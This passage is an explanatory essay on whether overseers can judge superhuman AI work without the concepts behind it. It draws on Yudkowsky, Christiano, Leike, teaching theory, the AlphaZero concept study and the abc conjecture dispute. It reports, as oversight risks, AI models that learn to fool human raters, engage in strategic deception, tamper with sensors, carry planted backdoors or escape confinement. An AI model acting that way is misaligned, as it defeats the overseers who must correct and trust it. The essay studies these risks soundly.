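# Whether judging superhuman work requires the concepts used to produce it

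## What does it mean to say that only those who grasp a new idea can judge it?

Overseeing an AI system means judging its work and, when the work is unacceptable, correcting the system or rejecting the work. To judge a piece of work is to decide whether it is correct, whether it works, or whether it is good to act on. Most proposals for overseeing systems that surpass people assume that judging work takes less effort than producing it. Researchers call this difference the generation–verification gap, where "generation" means producing an answer, a design or a plan and "verification" means judging one. A supervisor of modest ability can manage a far more capable worker if the gap is wide, but without a gap the supervisor has to redo the work or take it on trust.

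Some puzzles are much easier to check than to solve. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of sudoku, where a solver tries many candidates against the constraints but anyone can confirm a filled grid in moments. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives a more extreme example. Finding two 1000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible, but confirming them takes a split second because the verifier only has to multiply them. Cook adds that people tend to expect producing and verifying to take about the same effort, because they assume that a verifier has to retrace the producer's steps. Both puzzles involve checking in the narrow sense of judging work against a criterion fixed in advance. Much of the work that people would want from a superhuman system has no such criterion.

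### Training by human feedback

Developers already depend on human judgment when they train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's outputs and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those picks, and then adjust the language model until its outputs score well with the reward model. This can take relatively few human judgments. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike (2022), who then led OpenAI's work on alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), reports about 50,000 comparisons and 300,000 episodes of training for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

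The method works only as well as its raters can tell good outputs from bad. Many comparisons will mostly average out random mistakes, but not systematic ones. Raters who regularly prefer confident prose to accurate prose teach the model to sound confident. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects advanced AI to kill everyone by default, lists this danger as item 20 in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argues that the best predictor of human ratings includes the raters' predictable errors, so a system that learns to maximise ratings learns to seek those errors out. Paul Christiano, who helped develop training by human feedback, rejects much of Yudkowsky's essay, but his *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) lists the same difficulty among those he takes seriously. Leike also expects that models will at some point learn to fool their raters.

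### The argument and its premises

Raters of today's systems misjudge some work that they could have judged correctly with more time or care. The argument about new concepts is meant to show that for some work no amount of care would help. In this section, work is superhuman if no person or human team could have produced it with the concepts they had. A concept is new if it is a way of dividing up or describing a subject that the work relies on and the judge does not yet have.

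1. Superhuman work rests on new concepts.
2. Nobody can judge such work without grasping those concepts.
3. Grasping them costs about as much as producing the work.
4. So for superhuman work the generation–verification gap closes.

Let G be the effort of producing the work, L the effort of learning the concepts behind it, and C the effort of examining the work once the judge has learned them. If judging requires the concepts, it takes L + C. If learning them takes about as much effort as producing the work, L is close to G, and L + C is about G or somewhat more, so judging the work is no longer easier than producing it.

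The gap remains if the work needs no new concepts (L is zero), if a judge can manage without them (L drops out of the sum), or if L is small. A judge who has learned a concept can also reuse it to judge later work. If a hundred pieces rely on the same concepts, judging each one takes an average effort of L/100 + C. The argument is therefore strongest when each new piece of work introduces new concepts.

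Yudkowsky gives the best-known illustration in item 36. He writes that people from the thirteenth century who were shown the correct design of an air conditioner would not understand from it why the air comes out cold. An air conditioner heats a gas by compressing it, releases the heat outdoors, and then lets the gas expand, which cools it enough to chill a room. Someone who does not know that pressure and temperature are related sees only a pump and some pipes. The LessWrong entry *strong uncontainability* has a tenth-century version, in which someone who happened to imagine the exact blueprint would not expect it to cool a house until somebody explained how pressure relates to temperature.

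Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, includes a condition that other versions of the air conditioner example leave out. Its eleventh-century reader fails to recognise the sketch as a good solution when shown it "without running the air conditioner or explaining how it worked". But one could do either. Someone standing in front of the running machine would feel the cold air even if he didn't understand the drawing, so he could judge the result without the concepts behind it. If someone explained the machine to him, he may come to see why it works, which casts doubt on the claim that the concepts are hard to acquire.

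### Denying the premises one at a time

The premises are independent, in the sense that somebody can reject any one of them and accept the other two.

Superhuman work does not always rest on new concepts. By definition, people could not have produced it with the concepts they had, but the reason may be only the amount of labour it requires. No team can factor the product of Cook's two primes, yet the answer is a pair of ordinary prime numbers. Christiano raises this possibility for AI in general in his disagreement 22. He argues that AI systems are fast and cheap to run, and may transform the world well before they need a superhuman understanding of much of it. He also thinks they may build most of their scientific knowledge by explicit reasoning and inquiry that human scientists would recognise, which he considers plausible but very unclear. If he is right, overseers of early powerful systems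 will have too little time to review an enormous volume of work done in familiar terms.

Anyone who can run the air conditioner can judge it without understanding the concepts behind it. The same can be true of purely intellectual work. If an AI system found the two primes with a new branch of number theory that no mathematician could follow, a person could still confirm the answer by multiplying them, just as easily as before. But the thirteenth-century reader cannot judge the machine from its drawing alone. Whether judging requires the concepts therefore depends on what else the judge has, such as a criterion, a working copy, or a safe place to try it.

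Yudkowsky gives the least support to the premise that grasping new concepts takes about as much effort as producing the work. His favourite metaphor in *AGI Ruin* is a textbook from a hundred years in the future that contains all the simple ideas that turn out to work. With it, he thinks, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. That is one two-hundredth of the time, and it includes the building. He also gives an example from machine learning. For the first decades of the field, most neural networks used a fragile function, the sigmoid, at each unit. The ReLU, which works much better, is max(x, 0), which keeps positive numbers and turns the rest into zero. Researchers took decades to discover, validate and popularise it, but a student can learn it in a minute. Yudkowsky tells these stories to show how far alignment researchers are from having their own simple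 ideas, but they also imply that the effort of grasping the concepts (L) can be a tiny fraction of the effort of producing the work (G).

The textbook's imagined authors, however, are honest, and its ideas have survived a century of trials. An overseer who learns a concept from the system whose work they are judging has no assurance that the system is honest or that the concept has survived such trials. It may then be easy to learn what the concept means but still hard to find out whether it is sound.

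What oversight needs depends on which premise fails. If superhuman work requires no new concepts, oversight needs more reviewers and better tools for reading the work. If judges can do without the concepts, it needs criteria and safe trials. If people can learn the concepts easily, it needs explanations and some reason to trust whoever gives them.

### Who holds what

Yudkowsky comes close to this argument but does not assert all of it. In item 28 he writes that an AI smarter than people in some domain will consider options they do not, so they cannot think through everything it examines or foresee all the consequences of its outputs. In item 29 he adds that these outputs pass through a huge domain that people only partly know before having their real consequences, so people cannot tell by inspecting an output whether its consequences will be good. In item 30 he applies both points to a "pivotal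 act", his term for an action large enough to stop everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. Any such act that people cannot already carry out will draw on something the AI has worked out and they have not, so they will be unable to work out all its results from their own knowledge. He concludes that there is no output that is powerful enough to save the world, safe only after a human check, and possible for humans to check.

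His case rests on missing facts and unexplored options at least as much as on missing concepts, although he adds in item 33 that an AI's thoughts are made of alien concepts. He also needs the judge to know the results before anyone acts, because he expects a single failure at a dangerous level of capability to be final. This is why the obvious reply to the air conditioner story, that one could switch it on, does not persuade him. He tells the story in a passage about confining an AI and controlling its contact with people. The poorly understood machinery there is the human mind, and the design is a strategy for defeating its reader, so testing the design means letting the strategy work.

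Christiano answers items 28 to 30 in his disagreement 19. He calls the claim that humans could not verify an AI's proposals, including contributions to alignment research, "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". His reason is that, in his practical experience of research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He says that he states most of his disagreements without argument, and he supports this one with a single sentence. His evidence is how research usually goes, which he knows from having done a good deal of it. In that research, reviewers mostly share the concepts of the people they review and can repeat the experiments, which might not be true for superhuman work.

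Leike turns the same observation into a principle, that evaluation is easier than generation, and supports it with several examples. Most computer scientists believe that many problems whose answers can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. Sports spectators can tell who is winning even though they could never play at that level, and buyers can compare smartphones without being able to build one. Leike also argues that if judging an employee's work took as much effort as doing it, promotions and dismissals would be close to random, and companies that spent nothing on these decisions would outcompete the rest.

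His one case with numbers is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimates that writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours and four reviews take about 12. When the conference had separate committees review the same papers, they agreed on 77 percent of decisions to accept or reject. But if two committees each accepted a quarter of papers at random, they would agree on 62.5 percent. Agreement also doesn't show that the decisions were right. And NeurIPS reviewers are people who write NeurIPS papers, so the case supports the claim that judging work takes less time than producing it when the judges already have the concepts, but doesn't test what happens when the concepts are new.

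Leike also makes a more general point that does apply to new concepts. If alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, a human who solved the problem could not convince anyone else, and every developer would have to solve it again independently. The same would be true of any science in which new ideas spread from a few people to many others.

Leike also names cases where producing something is easier than judging it. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a squiggle is your signature, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than finding out whether a block of data is an encrypted dog. Two of his caveats bear directly on AI. The first is that an adversary can make work hard to judge. Someone who controls only the randomness during a model's training can plant a backdoor in it, and a reviewer who does not know this method will miss the flaw in the training code.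 Like the thirteenth-century reader, that reviewer can see the whole design but lacks a fact needed to judge it. The second is that some code may be too dangerous to run before it is reviewed, because it might break out of its confinement. Leike allows that rewriting such code from scratch could be easier than finding what someone has hidden in it. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he states the principle in a more limited form. He says that people cannot reliably evaluate an entire code base written by a model, but that when another model points to a possible bug, deciding whether it is one is much easier than finding it would have been.

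Two years after Yudkowsky's essay, the alignment researcher John Wentworth restated the pessimistic side. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) considers the keyboard, chair and refrigerator in his house. He claims that most such goods have flaws that the buyer did not notice, that make life worse, and that would have been worth paying to fix. Because buyers do not know what to look for, manufacturers have no reason to do better. Leike had said something similar of nutritional supplements, where consumers cannot test the contents and the market fills with poor products. Wentworth thinks this is the normal case. He expects AI systems that do alignment research for people to deliver work with the same kind of defect, and gives Christiano's contrary view a probability of about zero. He has also used the question of whether a computer program halts to argue that verifying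 a solution can be harder than producing one.

Several replies under the post dispute Wentworth's account of Christiano's view. One points out that Christiano's claim is comparative, so verification can be easier than generation and still be hard. A keyboard with hidden faults counts against Christiano only if its buyer could more easily have built a better one than found the faults. The argument about new concepts concludes that verification stops being easier than generation. Wentworth's examples of household goods suggest only that verification can remain easier while the judge still misses what matters, which is a weaker conclusion but would trouble an overseer just as much.

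### Three things a judge may have to decide

Part of this disagreement comes from the word "judge", which covers at least three tasks.

A judge may have to decide whether the work meets a specification, an exact statement of what the work must satisfy. A medieval coppersmith with a ruler and a drawing could check whether an air conditioner's pipes had the right lengths and joints without knowing what the pipes were for. The difficulty then lies in knowing whether the specification is right. In the discussion under Wentworth's post, one participant imagines an AI that gives him a mathematical proof that a certain refrigerator is the best one for him by his own long-term values. He would still not know whether to believe the proof, because he does not understand those values well enough to tell whether its assumptions about them are correct.

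A different task is to decide whether the work brought about the result. This calls for an outcome check, which tests what the work does or predicts without following how the work was produced. The thirteenth-century owner holds his hand in the stream of air. If he suspects that the weather has cooled the room instead, he switches the machine off, waits for the room to warm, and switches it on again. He needs a concept of cold, which he has, but not a concept of pressure. Similarly, in Wei's example of a large website, a team of engineers needs years to write the code, but a user can quickly see whether the site works.

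The broadest task is to judge whether the work is good overall, including its side effects and how it compares with the alternatives. Feeling cold air from an air conditioner is not enough to judge that. Refrigerators and air conditioners had used chlorofluorocarbons for decades when chemists worked out in the 1970s that these gases destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Owners could not have felt this damage, and for most of that time the manufacturers did not know about it either.

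Christiano and Wentworth have argued over real air conditioners. A portable unit with a single hose blows room air outdoors along with the heat, and warm air from outside seeps in to replace it. A second hose avoids this by supplying the unit with outside air. In *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion*, Wentworth reports a trial in which two hoses cooled about twice as well as one, with large error bars, and he puts the price of the extra hose at no more than about $20. He concludes that buyers choose the worse machine because they do not recognise the problem. Another participant, after reading up on the engineering, estimated the loss from using one hose at 20 to 30 percent, which would make the buyers' mistake a good deal smaller. On either figure, every owner can tell that cold air comes out, but few can tell that a slightly different machine would have served them better, because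 they lack the concept of replacement air. A short explanation would supply it, but feeling the cold air gives them no reason to ask for one.

The claim that judging work requires the concepts used to produce it is weakest for results that anyone can observe, such as whether something wins, works or sells. Most of Leike's examples are of this kind. The claim is much stronger when the question is whether something is good all things considered, which is Yudkowsky's question when he asks whether people can work out all the results of a plan. Wentworth, pressed in the discussion on whether he thinks all important properties are hard to verify, replies that the danger requires only one property that people cannot verify and that their survival depends on. He names strategic deception as a candidate.

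Christiano concedes more on this point than his disagreement 19 suggests. In a footnote to the same essay, he grants that an AI might tamper with its sensors in ways that people could not recognise even after examining its proposed actions for a very long time. He also grants that many bad actions have no consequences legible to humans for years, and that by the time such consequences appear, the world may be too complex for people to tell whether those consequences are good or bad.

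## Is a new concept cheaper to learn than to discover?

Learning a concept (L) should take less effort than producing the work that introduced it (G), because the discoverer has to test many candidates, most of which fail, while a teacher shows the learner only the one that worked. Chemistry students learn the periodic table in a few lessons, without trying out the arrangements of the elements that chemists proposed and dropped before Mendeleev's.

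This does not show how much smaller L is, or whether it is always smaller. Learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much information a learner needs, provides a way to measure the difference.

### How many examples does a teacher need?

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, defined a measure that they call the teaching dimension. In their model a concept is a rule that sorts every item in some collection into "yes" or "no", and a concept class is the set of rules that might be the right one. The teacher picks items and gives the learner the correct label for each. Teaching succeeds when only one rule in the class agrees with all the labels. The cost of teaching a rule is the smallest number of labelled examples that achieves this, and the teaching dimension of the class is the cost of its most expensive rule:

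For each concept in a class K, there is a smallest set of examples that only that concept agrees with. The teaching dimension of K, written TD(K), is the size of the largest of these sets.

The definition rules out secret codes, such as a prior agreement between teacher and learner that showing item 3 means "rule number 3". The examples have to work for any learner who discards the rules that the labels contradict.

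Suppose a concept is a cut-off in a row of a million points, so that every point below it is a "no" and every other point is a "yes". The points might be doses of a drug, and the cut-off the lowest dose that works. A teacher needs only two examples, the highest "no" and the lowest "yes". A learner who has no teacher but can ask for any point's label does best by repeatedly asking about the middle of the remaining range, which halves the possibilities each time. There are 1,000,001 possible cut-offs and 2^20 is 1,048,576, so this takes about 20 questions. A learner who receives labelled points at random needs about 1.5 million draws on average to see both of the teacher's examples.

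*A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012) makes the same comparison using a cut-off. After n random examples, the learner's error is roughly proportional to 1/n. If the learner chooses the questions, the error falls to about 1/2^n. With a teacher, the learner needs only two examples. Goldman and Kearns also prove that a learner who must identify the concept exactly needs at least as many questions as a good teacher needs examples, because the teacher could use those same questions and answers as the lesson.

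But a teacher does not always greatly reduce the number of examples a learner needs. Imagine a million closed boxes, at most one of which contains a prize. The concept class consists of every single box, plus the empty set for the case where there is no prize. The teacher can show that the prize is in box 417 by opening that box, but to show that there is no prize, the teacher has to open all million, because each empty box rules out only one possibility. A learner working alone would have to open just as many. Goldman and Kearns prove the result for the mirror image of this class and point out that it also holds for this one. The empty set is about as simple as a concept can be, so the difficulty of teaching it comes from the number of other concepts that differ from it by only one box.

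The class becomes easy to teach if the learner knows that there is a prize somewhere, because one example is then always enough. *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (2015) describes another remedy, recursive teaching, in which teacher and learner first set aside the concepts that are easiest to teach, then the easiest of those that remain, and so on. The concepts with a prize in a single box go first, and each needs one example. Only the empty set is left, and it needs no examples. In effect, the learner reasons that a teacher who had a prize to show would have shown it. This is reasonable if the teacher is helpful, but a teacher who wanted to hide a prize could do so by giving no examples.

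### What the learner must already have

Two examples were enough to teach the cut-off because the learner already knew that the points were in order and that a single cut divided them. If the learner instead thought any division of the million points into "yes" and "no" was possible, each example would settle only the point it labeled. Teaching the same concept would then take a million examples, 500,000 times as many.

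A learner whose class is too narrow can instead become certain of a wrong rule. Suppose the drug works only from dose 400,000 to dose 600,000, but the learner knows only cut-off rules. The teacher shows that dose 399,999 fails and dose 400,000 works. The learner concludes with complete confidence that every higher dose works too, and is wrong about 400,000 of them. If the teacher then shows that dose 600,001 fails, no rule the learner can think of fits the examples. More examples will not help until the learner thinks of a band.

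A concept is therefore easy to teach only if the learner already has in mind a suitable class of concepts that contains it and few close rivals. This helps explain why the examples in the previous section seem to support opposite conclusions. Students learn the ReLU in a minute because they already know what a function is, what a maximum is, and what a unit in a neural network does. The medieval reader of the air conditioner drawing has no concept of pressure to build on, so a lesson for him would have to start with much more basic ideas. How people acquire a whole framework that they cannot translate into their old one is a separate question for the philosophy of science.

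The teaching dimension counts examples, not hours of study. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) notes that the classic analysis also assumes a learner who keeps track of every hypothesis that still fits, usually from a finite or countable list, whereas many modern learning systems adjust continuous parameters and settle on one hypothesis. Human students don't match either description very well, and their teachers can also state a rule in words. So the model gives no estimate of L for a human judge, but it does explain why L is often small and what makes it large.

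Choosing the examples can also take the teacher considerable work. Goldman and Kearns show that finding the shortest set of examples for a given concept is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. A simple greedy method finds a set whose size is within a logarithmic factor of the shortest. If the teacher is an AI system, though, the overseer doesn't have to do this work.

### Teaching AlphaZero's chess concepts to grandmasters

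Chess has provided a direct test of whether people can learn concepts from a system that outplays them. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess only by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract concepts from AlphaZero that people do not have and teach them to grandmasters.

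They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that one can pass on to somebody else, who can then use it to solve a task. Inside AlphaZero they represent a concept as a direction in the space of the network's internal activations. To find one, they take a chess position and compare the line of play that AlphaZero chose with weaker lines that it considered and rejected. They then look for a vector v that satisfies

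v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ is the network's activation along the chosen line and z⁻ is its activation along a rejected one. Among the vectors that satisfy this, they choose the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which favours a simple concept over one that mixes many features. For some concepts the inequality runs the other way, because the purpose of the plan is to avoid something. They used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move, so the concepts were ones that the program had acquired late in its training.

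Many of the vectors found by the search applied to only one position or described something players already knew. To remove the first kind, Schut and colleagues tested whether each concept could be taught to another network, an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 percent of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others, which eliminated 97.6 percent of the concepts. To remove the second kind, they ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its vector more accurately from the activations for AlphaZero's games. This eliminated 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2 percent of the original candidates.

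The student networks provide a rough comparison of L and G. They reached their level after 50 passes over a small set of positions. Schut and colleagues report that reaching the same level by self-play would have taken 10,000 to 100,000 passes, or 200 to 2,000 times as many. The ratio is only approximate because the passes are not equal units of effort. The students were also unusually well prepared to learn, since each was an earlier version of its teacher, with the same architecture and much of the same training.

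Four grandmasters then took part, three rated between 2700 and 2800 and one between 2600 and 2700. Each first attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred line of play, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0 to 42 percent, from 33 to 58, from 25 to 42, and from 38 to 44. Each phase had only 12 to 16 puzzles per player, so the last gain was a single puzzle. Together, the four players solved 13 of 52 puzzles in the first phase and 24 of 52 in the last.

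One concept combined improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. In one of its puzzles, AlphaZero's plan is to attack with a bishop, provoke a pawn move that leaves a lasting weakness, and then withdraw the bishop. Players already knew this trick, but a later line seemed new. In that line, AlphaZero gives up its queen for two lesser pieces and keeps developing, which works only because of the weakened pawn. The grandmaster who studied this concept found AlphaZero's plan in none of the four puzzles beforehand and in two of four afterwards. Another player made no such progress with a concept about valuing space over winning back material. He had found the right move in an early puzzle, but in a later one he rejected AlphaZero's move because it seemed to let the opponent keep an extra pawn.

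Schut and colleagues observe that the concepts often combine familiar chess ideas in ways that go against the usual principles, which fits the lesson of the cut-off. The grandmasters already had ideas such as space, king safety and piece activity, and needed to learn when to weigh them differently. The study is good evidence that people can learn some of a superhuman system's knowledge when they are already close to it, but it doesn't show whether an ordinary club player could have learned the same concepts from a dozen puzzles.

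Schut and colleagues describe no comparison group of grandmasters who practised on ordinary puzzles, although they did make that comparison for the student networks. Some of the grandmasters' improvement may therefore have come from practice. Some may also have come from easier puzzles in the last phase, since they acknowledge that the difficulty varied. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so a player who had picked up AlphaZero's general style of play would score as well as one who had grasped the particular concept. The filters also selected concepts that were easy to teach to a network. Most of the discarded vectors may have been noise, but the study cannot show whether some were real concepts that are hard to teach.

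A more serious gap for oversight is that the study didn't test whether the grandmasters could reject plausible but unsound plans. They learned to find AlphaZero's moves, and every lesson came from AlphaZero's own best line. They had good reason to trust those lines, because AlphaZero wins. Even so, in the final phase they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their written comments and then chose a different one. Schut and colleagues suggest that the players may have learned the concept but fallen back on strategies they knew better.

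### Learning concepts in conversation

A language model can answer a learner's questions, which a set of puzzles cannot. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model should teach its concepts in conversation. The model would track what the user knows and finds confusing, offer clarifications without being asked, and adjust its explanations as it goes. The user would gradually learn how the model represents the subject. Kim, who also worked on the AlphaZero study, and her colleagues contrast this with "inspective" methods, in which researchers analyse a model's internal workings without its help.

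In a hypothetical chess example, a version of AlphaZero built on a language model would find out that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play. It would then name a new concept "super_chess_37" and design puzzles that lead up to it in small steps, while the player asks questions. The proposal draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn most from tasks that are slightly too hard to do alone but that they can do with guidance. In the terms of the previous examples, a good tutor would first find out what class of concepts the learner has and then extend it.

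Hewitt and colleagues developed a method, neologism learning, that adds a new word to a model's vocabulary for a concept that differs slightly from the human one. "Machine good", for instance, could stand for what the model treats as a good answer. People can then use the word in conversation with the model and ask about it, but it would take a separate test to show whether they have learned the concept from the discussion.

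Kim and colleagues expect such tests to be difficult. The learner's replies shape the lesson, so two people who start from the same question can get quite different explanations. Researchers will therefore struggle to repeat an experiment or isolate what made it work. Other language models could stand in for learners to some extent, but Kim and colleagues still think it essential to measure whether the conversation helped with a real task, such as finding a fault in a model faster.

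They also accept that the method depends on a cooperative teacher. They wrote in June 2025 that most advanced models did not consistently show severe and overt deception, and that people should use this period to catch up. They think inspective methods may suit high-stakes uses better when a model may be deceptive. They also suggest combining the two approaches by having researchers alter parts of the model's internal machinery while it explains what is happening. A lying model would then have to keep its story consistent with evidence the researchers can see for themselves.

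### Learning to use a concept and having reason to trust it

Someone can learn astrology well enough to cast the same horoscope as a professional astrologer. That person has acquired the concepts by the chess study's standard, because they can apply them to new cases and get the teacher's answer. But this ability gives them no reason to think that the position of Mars affects anyone's career.

In the million-point example, suppose a teacher claims that the cut-off lies between points 417,000 and 417,001. A learner who can look up labels independently needs two look-ups to confirm the claim, compared with about 20 to find the cut-off alone. This small generation–verification gap remains even if the teacher is a liar. But two look-ups are enough only if there is a single cut-off. If the learner has only the teacher's word for that, making certain of the rule takes a million look-ups. Random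 spot checks would take far fewer look-ups and would expose a large error, but they could easily miss a small exception.

In *A Computational Model of Teaching*, Jackson and Tomkins extend Goldman and Kearns's model by letting the teacher give the learner, in addition to examples, "trusted information" such as the size of the formula that describes the concept. Some of Goldman and Kearns's results need such information. For one class of logical formulas, the learner has to know in advance how many terms the formula has, because no set of examples can rule out more terms.

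An overseer who learns from the system under review is in a similar position. The system can easily provide examples, puzzles and explanations, and the overseer may be able to check many of them. It is harder to check that the examples are typical, or that the new categories leave out nothing important, and a mistake or deception may lie there. This checking is part of C, the effort of examination, in the sum L + C. In the argument about new concepts, C is a minor addition to L, but for a concept from an untrusted source, C may be larger than L.

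### The dispute over the abc conjecture

In a well-known case in mathematics, experts have spent years on new concepts without agreeing on whether the work is correct. The abc conjecture concerns two positive whole numbers, a and b, that have no common factor greater than 1, and their sum, c. It says that the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c is rarely much smaller than c. For 1 + 8 = 9, the primes are 2 and 3, so the product is 6, which is less than 9. In its exact form, the conjecture says that for any ε greater than zero, c exceeds the product raised to the power 1 + ε in only finitely many cases.

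In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki, of Kyoto University, released four papers in which he claimed to prove the abc conjecture using his own theory, inter-universal Teichmüller theory. Project LANA (2026), an international group of mathematicians examining the theory, writes in its interim report that the papers were extremely hard to check in the ordinary way because they were long, introduced many new terms, and depended on Mochizuki's earlier work. The new terms include Hodge theaters, prime strips, log-shells and the Theta-link. Supporters who tried to explain the theory warned other mathematicians against bringing their existing intuitions to it.

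LANA offers a toy model of one idea in Mochizuki's theory. The nonzero integers can be paired off with the nonzero polynomials whose coefficients are integers modulo 3, so that products always match. Sums do not match, because 1 + 1 is a prime number among the integers but equals −1 among the polynomials. Anyone who works with this pairing has to keep the two systems separate and ask which facts carry over when only multiplication is preserved. The theory addresses the same kind of question on a far larger scale, and LANA cautions that the toy model lacks many of its important concepts.

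In March 2018 the German mathematicians Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent several days in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. They later reported a serious defect in the third paper, between Theorem 3.11 and Corollary 3.12, where Mochizuki derives the inequality that leads to the abc conjecture. They drew a diagram that connects several copies of the real number line and found that different routes through it give different scales. Correcting the mismatch would introduce a factor so large that the inequality would be useless. They concluded that "small modifications will not rescue the proof strategy". Mochizuki replied that they had wrongly simplified the theory by treating as identical several objects that it has to keep distinct.

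A journal of Mochizuki's own institute accepted the papers in 2020 and published them in 2021. Mathematicians usually take acceptance by referees as a sign that someone has learned and checked the work, but this acceptance persuaded few of them. The blog post *Latest on abc*, from April 2020, points out that Mochizuki was the journal's chief editor and quotes Scholze saying that his judgment had not changed. It also quotes the number theorist Kiran Kedlaya, who had put considerable effort into trying to verify the proof and saw little change in the community's opinion since 2018. According to Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie*, most experts still consider the conjecture open, and hardly any of them want to comment.

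Kedlaya later joined LANA, which began preparing in 2023 and now has a little more than ten members, including Hoshi. It aims to express the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. From February 2025 to February 2026 the group held five intensive meetings, mostly on the passage from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12. LANA agrees with Scholze and Stix that their diagram is inconsistent, but does not think this refutes Mochizuki. On LANA's reading, he calculates the size of one object in two different ways on the same side of the Theta-link, rather than comparing quantities on opposite sides, and the proof depends on the two constructions agreeing. LANA has not found a proof that they do. Many members, but not all, believe the original paper does not contain a proof that one could formalise.

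Mochizuki has taken up formalisation too. He called it an important goal in an October 2025 report, and his *On the Formalization of IUT* (2026) presents Lean as a means of communication as well as verification, with skeletal code for the disputed step. After its February meeting, LANA shared a Lean skeleton of the argument with him, and his group wrote code meant to fill the gap. LANA welcomes the exchange but finds that the code still contains many "black boxes", parts assumed without proof. ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) confirms that in July 2026 the project was still suspending judgment on whether Mochizuki has proved the conjecture.

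The dispute gives only ambiguous support to the premise that new concepts take about as much effort to grasp as to produce. After fourteen years, a team of specialists with access to the author describes its collective knowledge of the theory as immature, but this may be partly because the proof has a gap. If it does, some of the effort has gone into looking for an argument that nobody has written down, and skill in learning concepts would not have made that quick. Finding the doubtful step has also been much easier than settling whether it holds. Scholze and Stix identified the passage in 2018, and LANA has since reached the same one by its own route, though it describes the problem differently.

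Learning the theory has not settled the dispute either. Mathematicians close to Mochizuki use its concepts fluently and accept the proof, but outsiders cannot treat their fluency as independent evidence, because people who find a theory convincing are more likely to spend years learning it. LANA tried to avoid this bias by pairing Hoshi, an expert in the theory, with members who had no stake in it. The group can now state precisely which agreement it needs and cannot prove, but it does not yet know whether the fault lies in the proof or in its own understanding.

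## Can work from a new framework be judged by the standards of the old one?

The mathematicians who disagree about Mochizuki's proof still agree about what a proof has to do, but scientists who disagree about a new theory may not agree about what a theory has to do. In 1962 two philosophers of science, Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend, claimed that some theories are incommensurable with the ones they replace, meaning that they share no common measure. The word comes from geometry, where the side and diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit of length fits a whole number of times into both. If Kuhn and Feyerabend were right, someone who knows only the old theory may have no fair way to judge the new one.

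### Meanings, standards and perception

Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* used "incommensurability" for three changes that he thought happened together. One is a change in the meaning of words, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* illustrates with "planet". In Ptolemy's astronomy, the Sun is a planet and the Earth is not, while in Copernicus's the reverse is true. "Planets orbit the Sun" is therefore true for Copernicus but incoherent in Ptolemy's vocabulary.

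Standards also change. Many followers of Aristotle and Descartes rejected Newton's theory because it did not explain why bodies attract each other, which they expected any theory of mechanics to do. According to Kuhn, physicists who accepted Newton's theory stopped treating the question as legitimate, until general relativity answered it. Kuhn also thought that training shapes perception, so an Aristotelian saw a weight falling under constraint where a Newtonian sees a pendulum.

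Feyerabend was concerned only with meanings. In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, written twenty years later, Kuhn recalled that he had used the term "incommensurable" more broadly but that Feyerabend had made the more sweeping claims. Feyerabend held that if two theories are incommensurable, a prediction from one can neither logically agree nor logically conflict with a prediction from the other. An Aristotelian and a Newtonian may both say that the ball fell down, but the Aristotelian means that its impetus pushed it towards its natural place, while the Newtonian means that gravity pulled it towards the centre of the Earth.

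Kuhn repeatedly denied that scientists cannot compare such theories, and Feyerabend thought an experiment could still decide between them. His example was Brownian motion, the random jitter of tiny grains in a liquid. Einstein predicted its statistics from the theory that heat is the motion of molecules. Observations confirmed his predictions and so supported that theory over an older account of heat, even though, in Feyerabend's view, "temperature" means something different in each.

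### Priestley and Lavoisier on the same experiments

One of Kuhn's main examples is the chemical revolution of the late eighteenth century. Decades earlier, Georg Ernst Stahl had developed the theory that everything that burns contains a common ingredient called phlogiston and gives it off in burning. In this theory, a metal consists of phlogiston and an earthy powder, its calx. Strong heat in air drives out the phlogiston and leaves the calx. Charcoal is rich in phlogiston, so heating the calx with charcoal restores the metal. Antoine Lavoisier instead took the metal to be the simple substance and the calx to be metal combined with part of the air. Chemists now call that part oxygen and the calx an oxide.

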